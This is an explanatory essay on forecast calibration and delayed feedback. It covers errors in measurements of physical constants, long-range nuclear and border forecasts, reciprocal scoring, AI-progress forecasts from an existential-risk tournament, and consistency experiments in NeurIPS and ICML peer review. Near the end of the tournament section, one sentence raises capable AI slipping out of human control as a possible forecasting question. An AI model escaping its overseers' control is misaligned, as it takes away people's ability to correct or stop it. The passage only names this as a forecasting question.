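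The tournament's questions also covered short periods, staying open for an average of 114 days and at most about a year and a half. Tetlock's experts had been most overconfident about the long-term future of the countries they knew best. The tournament shows that training and teamwork can nearly remove overconfidence in forecasts a few months ahead, but it did not test whether they would help with forecasts that take a decade or more to check.

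## Physical constants and long-range forecasts

Some judgements, such as measurements of physical constants, can be reliably checked only after a decade or more. The speed of light does not change, and physicists measured it more precisely as their instruments improved, so later values showed how far off the earlier ones were.

Physicists report a measurement with an error bar, for example 299,774 ± 6 kilometres per second. The figure after the ± sign is usually a standard deviation, a measure of how far the result is likely to be from the truth. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the true value lies within one standard deviation of the result about 68% of the time, and within two about 95%. An error bar therefore expresses confidence, and it can be too narrow, like the ranges Canadian intelligence analysts gave for city populations.

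Random errors scatter the readings, so a physicist can estimate them from the scatter and reduce them by taking more readings. Systematic errors push every reading in the same direction, and more readings do not reveal them. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives an example from the particle collider LEP. For the collider's first five years, nobody thought local trains might affect measurements of the Z boson's mass. Then physicists found that current leaking from an electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and changing its magnetic field.

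### Counting surprises

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements and recommended values with later ones. They counted a surprise whenever a new result fell more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. If the old error bars were right, this should happen about 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that surprises occurred about 10% to 40% of the time. The physicists did only somewhat better than people in psychological experiments, where 20% to 45% of true values typically fall outside the ranges that people are 98% sure contain them.

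The 2% benchmark is too strict if the new result also has a sizeable error. Two calibrated measurements with equal error bars would differ by more than 2.3 of the old measurement's standard deviations about 10% of the time. If the new measurement were twice as precise as the old one, they would differ by that much about 4% of the time. The lower end of the range is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, but a surprise rate of 40% is far too high for error in the new result to explain.

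The blog Overcoming Bias gives more detail from the study, with a slightly different range. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% were surprises. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share of surprises ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. One surprise in a set of 14 is 7%, and well-calibrated physicists would have at least one in a set that size about a quarter of the time.

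Henrion and Fischhoff argue that physicists cannot avoid subjective judgement when they estimate systematic errors. They compare physicists' narrow error bars with the overconfidence that psychologists find in other people. The history of speed-of-light measurements suggests that physicists also influenced one another.

### How physicists agreed on the wrong speed of light

In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac traces measurements of the speed of light. In 1935 Pease and Pearson published a value based on almost 3,000 observations from an experiment that the physicist Albert Michelson had started in California. Others soon obtained similar values with different equipment. Raymond Birge reviewed the results in 1942 and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s. After the Second World War, new measurements were higher, and in 1957 the International Scientific Radio Union adopted 299,792.5 ± 0.4 km/s.

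| Source | Speed of light (km/s) | Distance below the 1957 value, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.2 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 |
| Birge's recommendation, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | 4.1 |

If Birge's error bar had been right, the chance of an error this large would have been about 1 in 27,000. He had also supplied the ±6 for Pease and Pearson's result. Their observations formed a sharp peak with long tails, and Birge took the error bar from the peak alone because he considered the scattered observations bad. The standard deviation of all the observations is 13.3, which would put their result only about 1.4 standard deviations from the 1957 value.

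A reviewer who combines several measurements can justify a narrower error bar if the measurements' errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. The results by Anderson and Hüttel would not have counted as surprises, but every one of them was too low, so their errors did not cancel.

In 1957 Birge noted that eight results, from six investigators using four methods, had agreed on average twice as well as their error bars implied, which should have been a warning. He blamed the way physicists look for errors. In his account, a new apparatus usually gives results far from the accepted value at first, so the investigator looks for errors until the result comes close to that value, and then stops looking.

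Suppose an apparatus for measuring the speed of light has two faults, one that adds 25 km/s to the result and another that subtracts 17 km/s. The true speed is 299,792 km/s, so the first result is 299,800. The investigator finds and corrects the first fault and gets 299,775. This matches the accepted value, so he publishes without finding the second fault. If the accepted value had been right, he would have kept looking.

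Peer scrutiny did not catch the mistake. Two further surveys, in 1944 and 1947, seemed to confirm Birge's value for the speed of light. But radar provided a check that did not depend on what physicists expected. During the war, British engineers had used it to guide bombers, calculating an aircraft's position from the time a signal took to return. They found that Birge's value produced consistent errors, which mostly disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s instead. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy when he compared distances measured by an American radar system with surveys on the ground. He questioned the speed of light only after checking the equipment and the calculations.

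### Disagreement across the sciences

Bailey used a much larger collection, with about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity by dividing the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results, and u₁ and u₂ are their standard deviations. Because the formula includes both uncertainties, an imprecise later measurement cannot make an earlier one's stated uncertainty look too small.

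| Field | z above 2 | z above 3 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medicine | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |
| Expected with normal errors | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |

Medical researchers judged their uncertainty about as well as physicists did. Researchers judged it no better for important quantities. Measurements of the physical constants had some of the worst disagreements, largely because of Newton's gravitational constant, and quantities with ten or more measurements showed no better agreement than the rest.

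Wider error bars would solve only part of the problem. If particle physicists doubled theirs, the share of pairs that differ by more than two standard deviations would fall to between 2.4% and 7.5%, close to the 5% or so that a normal distribution predicts. But 0.4% would still differ by more than five standard deviations, roughly 7,000 times as many as predicted. Physicists who judged by the small errors would therefore greatly underestimate how often large ones occur.

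In the comparisons between laboratories, all the laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. These laboratories disagreed most. That fits Birge's explanation, as does Bailey's finding that physics measurements agree more closely when they are published around the same time. But the comparisons also cover different subjects, from toxicology to chemistry, and include commercial laboratories. In the most extreme case, one laboratory seems to have made a blunder.

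Six leading national laboratories had nearly normally distributed errors when they measured physical standards such as length and mass, but far more extreme disagreements in chemical analysis, such as measuring the mercury in salmon. An institution can therefore judge its uncertainty well on one task and badly on another, as Kahneman and Klein argue of individual professionals.

Particle physicists have responded to past false alarms by requiring a result five standard deviations from what existing theory predicts before they claim a discovery. They can also wait for a better measurement, which will probably settle the matter, because uncertainty in nuclear and particle physics typically halves every 15 years. Medical researchers are in a worse position because halving the uncertainty can take four times as many patients. Their new measurements are typically less precise than the best earlier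 one, so a later result that disagrees with it may be wrong.

Forecasts of social and economic trends have even larger errors relative to their stated ranges. Hammitt and Shlyakhter discuss nearly 400 projections of American energy demand in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The forecasters gave each projection a lower and an upper limit but no probability, so the researchers treated the limits as a 68% range. The later projections were more accurate but no better calibrated, because their ranges were also narrower and the errors were just as large relative to them.

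### Political forecasts over 25 years

Old long-range forecasts are often impossible to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that many are too vague and that agencies may stop collecting the figures a forecast refers to. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses an unusual set of precise forecasts, which Tetlock collected alongside those for his 2005 book.

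In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, another 34 people answered similar questions, and 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. The researchers chose events that are uncommon but not unheard of, and left out countries such as Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. People counted as experts if they had worked or published on the topic. There were 4 nuclear experts in 1988, and 11 nuclear experts and 9 border experts in 1997.

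| Group | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders, experts | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders, others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

The nuclear experts did better than the other forecasters, almost entirely because they were better at discriminating between countries that would go nuclear and those that wouldn't. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the experts to exaggerate the threat, since doing so makes their field seem important, but the experts overestimated it less than the others did. When experts gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. In forecasts about borders, experts did no better than non-experts.

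Accuracy also fell faster on the border questions, where the Brier score rose by about 0.005 for each additional year, compared with 0.002 on the nuclear weapons questions. How far ahead people can forecast seems to depend on the subject, although two subjects are too few to say why.

The low calibration errors are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. Most of the events did not happen, and forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%. The researchers told them to round very small probabilities down to zero, so 65% of forecasts were zero.

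The experts' advantage on nuclear weapons also rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and India had already exploded a device in 1974. Anyone who picked these three would have scored well, whether or not they understood proliferation in general. Tetlock and colleagues list further weaknesses, including small samples, crude measures of expertise and about a minute's thought per country. They present the study as evidence that some long-range forecasting skill is possible, not as a measure of how common it is.

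Forecasts over several periods can also be checked for consistency immediately. If an event has a constant probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Someone who sees a 20% risk over five years should therefore give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Most people who started at 10% or more gave lower probabilities for the longer periods than this formula does, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first number. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. The formula does not show whether the initial 20% was right, and a forecaster may have good reasons to expect the risk to fall.

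### What delay does to learning

Rain forecasters can learn from daily results, but someone who makes a 25-year forecast at 35 learns the outcome at 60. She gets one or two rounds of feedback in a career. By then, what she learns may be out of date because the conditions that led to her error have changed.

A forecaster may not remember what she originally thought. Yudkowsky (2008) describes hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out consider it much more predictable than people who had to forecast it. Baruch Fischhoff, who later co-wrote the study of physical constants, and Ruth Beyth tested the bias's effect on memory in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975). Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for possible events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Weeks or months later, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them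 to recall their answers. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not.

Misremembering old forecasts can make a forecaster seem much better than she was. Suppose she gave 40% to each of 100 events, and 40 of them happened. She was well calibrated but had no discrimination, and her Brier score was 0.24. Years later she remembers saying 50% for the 40 that happened and 30% for the others. If she scores herself from memory, her Brier score improves to 0.154, and she seems to have known which events were more likely.

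A written probability prevents this, but people can still judge the forecast unfairly. In Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), participants rated decisions that other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision more favourably when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

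It is sometimes reasonable to learn from an outcome. If a patient dies and the family doesn't know what the surgeon knew, the death is some evidence that the surgeon overlooked something. Baron and Hershey's participants had the relevant information in front of them, so they didn't have this reason to rely on the outcome.

With rare events, a single outcome can reverse a ranking. The forecasters of 1997 also estimated the risk of nuclear war. On average, the nuclear experts put the risk over the next ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No nuclear war happened, and the experts got the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06 over the ten- and 25-year forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the same forecasts would have given the experts the worse score, 0.85 against 0.73. A decade without nuclear war is only slightly more likely if the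 risk is 5% than if it is 13%, so the absence of war is weak evidence about which group was right.

A forecaster who wants to learn more than this from one outcome needs a record of her reasons. Suppose two people correctly predicted in 1997 that North Korea would test a bomb. One had studied its reactors, and the other thought that nearly every hostile government would soon have nuclear weapons. They get the same score on that question, but the second person's reasoning would have led to wrong predictions about Libya and Iraq. Without written records, both may later remember having relied on the better argument.

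Physicists could work out what had gone wrong with estimates of the speed of light because the records survived. In 1965, Cohen and Dumond used Pease and Pearson's observations to recalculate the standard deviation and saw how much Birge had narrowed it. Under international guidance on measurement, laboratories should now list each source of uncertainty separately. According to Isaac, the committee responsible for the guidance rejects adding a large, arbitrary allowance for unknown errors. Such an allowance might improve calibration, but a later physicist could not use it to find which part of the estimate to correct.

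Experts often resist making such records. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* notes that climate scientists have been reluctant to state their confidence explicitly, even after people read more confidence into vague forecasts than the scientists intended.

### Scoring people on other people's answers

If nobody can wait for the outcome, organisers can score forecasters against each other. In reciprocal scoring, they divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If a forecaster expects the others to be well informed and to try hard, her best guess at their answer is usually her own best estimate of the truth.

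Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). On short-term questions with known outcomes, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on what happened. That is encouraging, but a good forecaster can expect the other group to be nearly right on such questions. It is much less clear what a group will believe about the year 2100, or whether its belief will be accurate.

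Reciprocal scoring, which rewards experts for predicting each other's answers, could discourage them from questioning an accepted value. Suppose a physicist in 1942 suspected that the speed of light was near 299,792 km/s, but her payment depended on predicting other physicists' answers. She would expect to earn more by answering 299,776 km/s, the accepted value, and the organisers would never learn that she disagreed. Birge thought that physicists already stopped looking for errors once their results matched the accepted value, and reciprocal scoring would pay them to do so.

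The method is therefore safer for reducing careless errors than for finding out whether a whole field is mistaken. Organisers could reduce this risk by also asking people for their own views and reasons, without a reward. They would still have to decide what to do when those views differ from the rewarded answers.

### Do accurate short-term forecasts support long-term views?

A more direct substitute is to score people on events that come sooner. Citations, for example, are an early but imperfect sign of whether a scientific paper will matter. In politics, the nuclear experts who forecast well over ten years also did so over 25, but the periods overlap, so an early success also counts towards the later score. Their record also could not settle the most distant question, whether there would be a nuclear war within 100 years. Experts put the probability at 40% and non-experts at 42%.

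In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected short- and long-term forecasts from the same 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By 2025 some of the short-term questions had answers, and the institute published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Three questions were about AI systems' scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as one did in July 2025.

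| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios together would be wrong because the same rapid improvement in language models underlies all four results, so someone who misjudged that improvement would get all four questions wrong.

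The tournament's short-term results did not show whether people should trust the experts more about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions as a whole, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. The institute also found no strong relationship between how accurate people were and how much risk they saw in the long run.

The AI questions are more relevant than the others, but they test only part of the disagreement. A forecaster who gave a low probability of extinction because she expected slow progress now has a reason to raise her estimate. Another may have expected capable AI but thought people would keep control of it, and an AI winning a mathematics medal is little evidence against that view. To test it, an organiser would need an early event that this second forecaster considers unlikely and a more worried one considers likely, such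 as a specific failure of control by a set date.

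## Peer review at a machine-learning conference

Researchers who submit a paper to a scientific conference get a verdict within a few months. Several other researchers read the paper, score it and advise the organisers whether to accept it. The organisers of NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, have twice measured how much this verdict depends on which reviewers read the paper. The results matter to authors because computer science papers are often published in their final form at a conference, as well as presented there.

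### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions. At least three reviewers read each one, and a more senior researcher, called an area chair, settled the decision with the two programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence. The programme chairs also ran an experiment, which they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about a tenth of the papers at random and had two committees judge each one independently. The conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Four papers dropped out, which left 166.

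| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5%. Before the results came out, Cortes had predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median answer on a public forecasting site was about 30%.

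Although the forecasts were accurate, the result surprised many researchers. They mostly discussed it as a different statistic, that each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. This statistic describes the same 43 disagreements but sounds worse because it leaves out the 101 papers that both committees rejected. It is also less precise, because each committee accepted fewer than 45 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share was between 38% and 64%, compared with 25% for committees that choose at random.

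### What goes into a review score

Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10. To find out why they disagreed, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer offset + individual opinion

Shared quality is the part of a review score that depends only on the paper. The reviewer offset is the same for every paper a reviewer reads, and is negative for a harsh reviewer. Individual opinion is the rest of the score, and reflects how much the reviewer likes or dislikes that paper.

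The model can separate the three because each paper had several reviewers and most reviewers had several papers. If a reviewer scores all four of her papers a point lower than their other reviewers do, she probably has a low offset. If she agrees with the others on three papers and scores only the fourth lower, the difference is more likely to be individual opinion.

From about 6,000 scores, the model estimated a variance of 1.28 for shared quality, 0.24 for reviewer offset and 1.27 for individual opinion. The organisers could estimate and subtract the offsets. Individual opinion made up 1.27/(1.28 + 1.27), or about 50%, of the remaining variance, which is the basis for the claim that half the variation in scores is subjective.

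A judgement counted as "subjective" can still be careful. If only one reviewer knows that an idea is old, her low score will count as individual opinion. Reviewers may also weigh novelty and rigour differently. Shared quality includes any prejudice the reviewers have in common.

Averaging several scores cancels out some of the individual opinion. If each committee averages the scores of *k* reviewers, the model implies that the correlation between the two committees' averages should be

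1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/k)

This gives 0.50 for one reviewer, 0.75 for three and 0.86 for six, so each extra reviewer helps less than the one before.

The actual correlation was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the figure for single reviewers. The committees averaged about three reviews per paper, so they agreed less than the model predicts. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another. If so, some of what the model counts as shared quality was shared only within one committee, and more than half of the variation depended on who did the reviewing.

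### Seven years of citations

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees can agree and both be wrong, for example if both choose papers by the number of references. Nobody has a list of the papers that NeurIPS should have accepted in 2014, so Cortes and Lawrence used the citations that the submissions had received by 2021, seven years later, as delayed feedback on the reviews.

Among the 414 accepted papers, the researchers found no significant correlation between the average review score and later citations (0.051, with a standard error of 0.049). They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared at other conferences or in journals. For these papers, the correlation was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038. The researchers concluded that the reviewers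 were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

Restricted range explains part of this difference. Height predicts success at basketball less well among professional players than among the general public, because nearly all professionals are tall. Likewise, nearly all accepted papers have high scores. Suppose review scores are normally distributed, the conference accepts the top-scoring quarter of papers, and scores relate to citations in the same way across the whole range. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then imply about 0.30 among all papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.051 is about two standard errors below 0.15, so the reviewers may have been worse at ranking good papers than poor ones, but the evidence is not strong.

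Combining accepted and rejected papers avoids the restricted range, and scores and citations then seem strongly related. But accepted papers came out earlier and got attention from the conference, so some of their extra citations are a result of the decision, like the tips in Einhorn and Hogarth's example of the waiter. Outcomes are also missing for 584 rejected papers. Many of these may never have appeared anywhere, and if they also had low scores, the true correlation among rejected papers could be higher than 0.22.

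In a later study, *Self-rankings as a predictor of scientific impact beyond peer review*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern among papers submitted in 2023 to ICML, another large machine-learning conference. They compared the highest- and lowest-scoring papers by the same author. Among accepted papers, those with higher final scores received significantly more citations over 16 months, but the difference was not significant among rejected and withdrawn papers. Reviewers may therefore not be generally better at recognising weak papers than strong ones.

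Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. Researchers cite papers to criticise them as well as to build on them, and a sound paper on an unfashionable subject may get few citations. The reviewers' main score covered rigour, clarity and originality as well as importance, so it was not meant to predict citations. NeurIPS separately asked reviewers whether a paper might have a major impact, and among accepted papers the correlation between their answers and citations was only 0.16.

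The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is because clear writing makes a paper easier both to judge and to use. This doesn't show that confident reviewers judged papers more accurately, because a reviewer who was certain that a clear paper was bad would also have contributed to the correlation.

### The experiment repeated

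By 2021 NeurIPS was receiving more than 9,000 submissions, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more arbitrary. The programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). This time, neither committee knew that the other was judging the same paper.

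| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The review process had not become noticeably more arbitrary by 2021, although the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a modest change. In 2021, authors were supposed to answer both sets of reviews, but for 50 papers they replied only to the committee that had given the higher scores, which may have increased the disagreement.

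Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might go either way, and if such decisions count as agreeing with either verdict, disagreement falls from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite verdicts.

The committees agreed least about the best papers. One recommended 29 papers for a talk or other special recognition, and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists. In making these choices, the committees also considered how many people a paper would interest, which may be even harder to agree on than its quality.

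After the conference announced its decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, members said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did they say the other committee had been right. The answers covered only 99 of the 203 disputed papers, and the members who replied may have been more diligent than the rest, with better reasons to stand by their decisions. But when two committees really disagree about whether to accept a paper, one of them is wrong, so if the members who replied were representative, many of those who stood by their decision were wrong.

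### How authors rate their chances

Shortly after the submission deadline, the 2021 chairs also asked authors for the probability that NeurIPS would accept each of their papers. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2024) report the survey in *How do authors' perceptions of their papers compare with co-authors' perceptions*. The question included NeurIPS's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%. The chairs received 9,907 predictions, about 27% of the total possible if every author had answered for each of their papers.

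Authors gave their papers a median predicted chance of acceptance of 70% and an average of 67.7%, but NeurIPS accepted 25.8% of submissions. More than 5% of predictions were 100%. Predictions up to 35% were fairly well calibrated. Above that, a higher prediction did not mean a higher chance of acceptance, so papers that authors rated at 90% did no better than those they rated at 50%.

An author who gave every paper a 25% chance would have had a Brier score of about 0.19, and one who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Every group did worse than both on average. Men scored 0.40 and women 0.44, a small but statistically significant difference. Authors whom NeurIPS had invited to review scored 0.36, and the most senior group, those invited to oversee reviewers, scored 0.33, although the gap between these two groups could be due to chance.

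Some authors may have exaggerated in case their co-authors or reviewers saw the answers, although the survey promised confidentiality. The low response rate is also a concern, but 27% of the predictions were for papers that NeurIPS later accepted, so the authors who replied did not have unusually weak papers.

### Overconfidence about the paper or the process

Authors' predictions were too high only partly, at most, because they forgot how much depends on the choice of reviewers. If every author knew exactly how their paper compared with the others but ignored luck, those with papers in the top quarter would predict nearly 100% and the rest nearly zero. These predictions would be too extreme, but they would average about 25%. For the average to reach 67.7%, authors must have overrated their papers relative to other people's, or expected reviewers to be much more generous than the 21% rate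 implied.

Many authors must also have underestimated the role of luck. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee had accepted had about a 49% chance of acceptance by the other. So even an author who knew that one committee had accepted her paper should usually have put its chance with the second below 70%. Some outstanding papers deserved a higher estimate, but fewer than half of all submissions did.

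The survey also asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When NeurIPS accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time. This need not reflect biased authors or incompetent reviewers, because co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other 32% of the time, although they knew the work equally well and had no obvious reason to favour one paper over the other.

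A second committee might not have done much better. If one committee accepted one of two random papers and rejected the other, the 2021 results imply that a second committee would make the same two decisions about 42% of the time and the opposite two about 8% of the time. It would accept both or reject both the other 50% of the time. If a coin toss settled these ties, the two committees would rank the papers differently in 33% of cases. The second committee's scores would probably settle ties better than a coin toss, but two papers by the same author may also be harder to rank than two random ones. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to rank papers objectively.

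### What authors know about their own papers

Authors' rankings of their own submissions contain useful information. Before the 2023 ICML reviews came out, Su and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality. The researchers could later count citations for papers by 797 of these authors. The papers ranked highest received an average of 20 citations over 16 months, twice as many as those ranked lowest. The ratio was similar among accepted papers and among rejected ones. The most-cited paper had 979 citations. Its authors had ranked it first, but reviewers had given it a lower final score than the authors' other submissions.

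Su and colleagues also tested how well they could use the rankings to identify the most-cited quarter of papers. Of the papers they selected this way, 31.8% were in that quarter, compared with 30.7% for final review scores and 25% for random choice. Among accepted papers, the figure for rankings was only 26.1%. Authors may also have helped their favourites, for instance by giving more talks about them. The difference remained when the researchers excluded self-citations.

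These results fit the distinction between calibration and discrimination. Authors greatly overestimate the chance that a conference will accept their papers, but they have some idea which of their papers is best. Asking for a ranking avoids this overestimation, because an author cannot put every paper first. ICML used such rankings in 2026 to check its reviews. It alerted area chairs to about 1,000 submissions for which the author's ranking differed sharply from the reviewers' scores, and the chairs could re-examine the reviews or ask for another.

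In ICML's 2023 survey, authors knew that their rankings would not affect decisions. Once rankings do affect decisions, authors may put a weaker paper first because it needs more help. Su and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that honest ranking is the best strategy under certain conditions, but the 2023 data cannot show whether authors will rank honestly when decisions depend on it.

### What reviewers miss

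Beygelzimer and colleagues found that one committee sometimes noticed a faulty proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted were finally rejected for flaws that the chairs considered fatal. Comparing two committees cannot reveal mistakes that both missed, but researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by deliberately putting some into a paper.

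*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each of the three test papers contained nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

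If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of noticing any given error, three reviewers together would find about 64% of the errors. The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are easier to see than others, so reviewers will often find the same ones. Machine-learning reviewers might do better or worse than medical ones, since they check different things, such as proofs and computer experiments.

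The trial also tested training, as Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) describe in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. Some reviewers attended a workshop, others received a self-study package, and a control group got neither. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes reform of scientific publishing, both trained groups found more major errors than the control group soon afterwards, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

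Some journals have sent reviewers the editor's rating of each review as feedback. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 analysis, combined experiments on this kind of feedback with others on training and mentoring. It found no clear effect on the quality of reviews, though the results varied too much to rule out a benefit. An editor's rating is also only another opinion. A reviewer can learn from it that her report was thorough, but not how many errors she missed, unless the editor knows where they are.

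A more specific task may help reviewers. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online checklist after a short training module. They judged whether manuscripts adequately reported each of nine items, and got 6.39 right on average. The journals' usual review process got 5.03 right, only slightly better than the 4.5 expected from guessing. The usual reviewers may have noticed some omissions but not thought them worth mentioning. The checklist also covers only how completely a trial is reported, not how good the trial is.

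### Reviewing more than 20,000 papers

NeurIPS has continued to grow since the 2021 experiment. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports 21,575 submissions to the main track and 20,518 reviewers. The chairs believe that this growth makes reviewing noisier, partly because they have to recruit less experienced reviewers and partly because new subjects lack established experts. Su and colleagues add that conferences now rely more on students and language models for reviewing. The NeurIPS chairs nevertheless think that their decisions were consistent with the standards of earlier years. They accepted 24.5% of submissions, about the same share as before, but this shows only that the conference remained as selective. They did not report a new experiment with two committees.

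Some of the feedback authors received in 2025 was misleading. The chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or remained critical in private discussions with the area chair. An author who sees the higher score concludes that her arguments worked. If the paper is then rejected, she may think the area chair overruled a satisfied reviewer. In other cases, area chairs did recommend rejecting highly rated papers, because they had found serious problems that the reviewers missed. The chairs do not say how common either situation was.

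### What an author can learn from a review

In 2021 Rastogi and colleagues surveyed authors again after they had seen the first reviews but before they knew the decisions. In about half of the answers, authors reported that their opinion of their paper had changed. Even for papers that NeurIPS later rejected, authors reported a higher opinion in more than 30% of the answers. Some reviewers may have pointed out strengths that the authors had overlooked, or authors may have paid more attention to praise than to criticism. Only 12% of those eligible replied, and some authors with bad reviews had already withdrawn their papers. The survey cannot show whether the new opinions were more accurate than the old ones.

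An author learns fairly little from the decision itself. In the 2021 experiment, rejection by one committee lowered a paper's chance of acceptance by the other only from about 23% to 15%. An author whose paper is rejected should therefore be somewhat less confident of its chances elsewhere, but one rejection is a poor reason to abandon it. About a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at other conferences or in journals.

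Specific criticisms are more useful than scores because an author can check many of them herself. For example, she can check a claim that her proof fails at the third step, however confident or experienced the reviewer is. A comment that the result is not interesting mainly reflects the reviewer's taste, unless others independently say the same. A lack of criticism is weak evidence that a paper is sound, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers typically missed six of the nine major errors.

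An author can also use past decisions to correct her forecasts. That record may take years to build, but she could make most of the correction at once by starting from the conference's acceptance rate. Both methods would improve her predictions of committees' decisions, but not her judgement of whether her findings are true. To find that out, someone has to repeat the research, and other scientists can try to predict the result beforehand.

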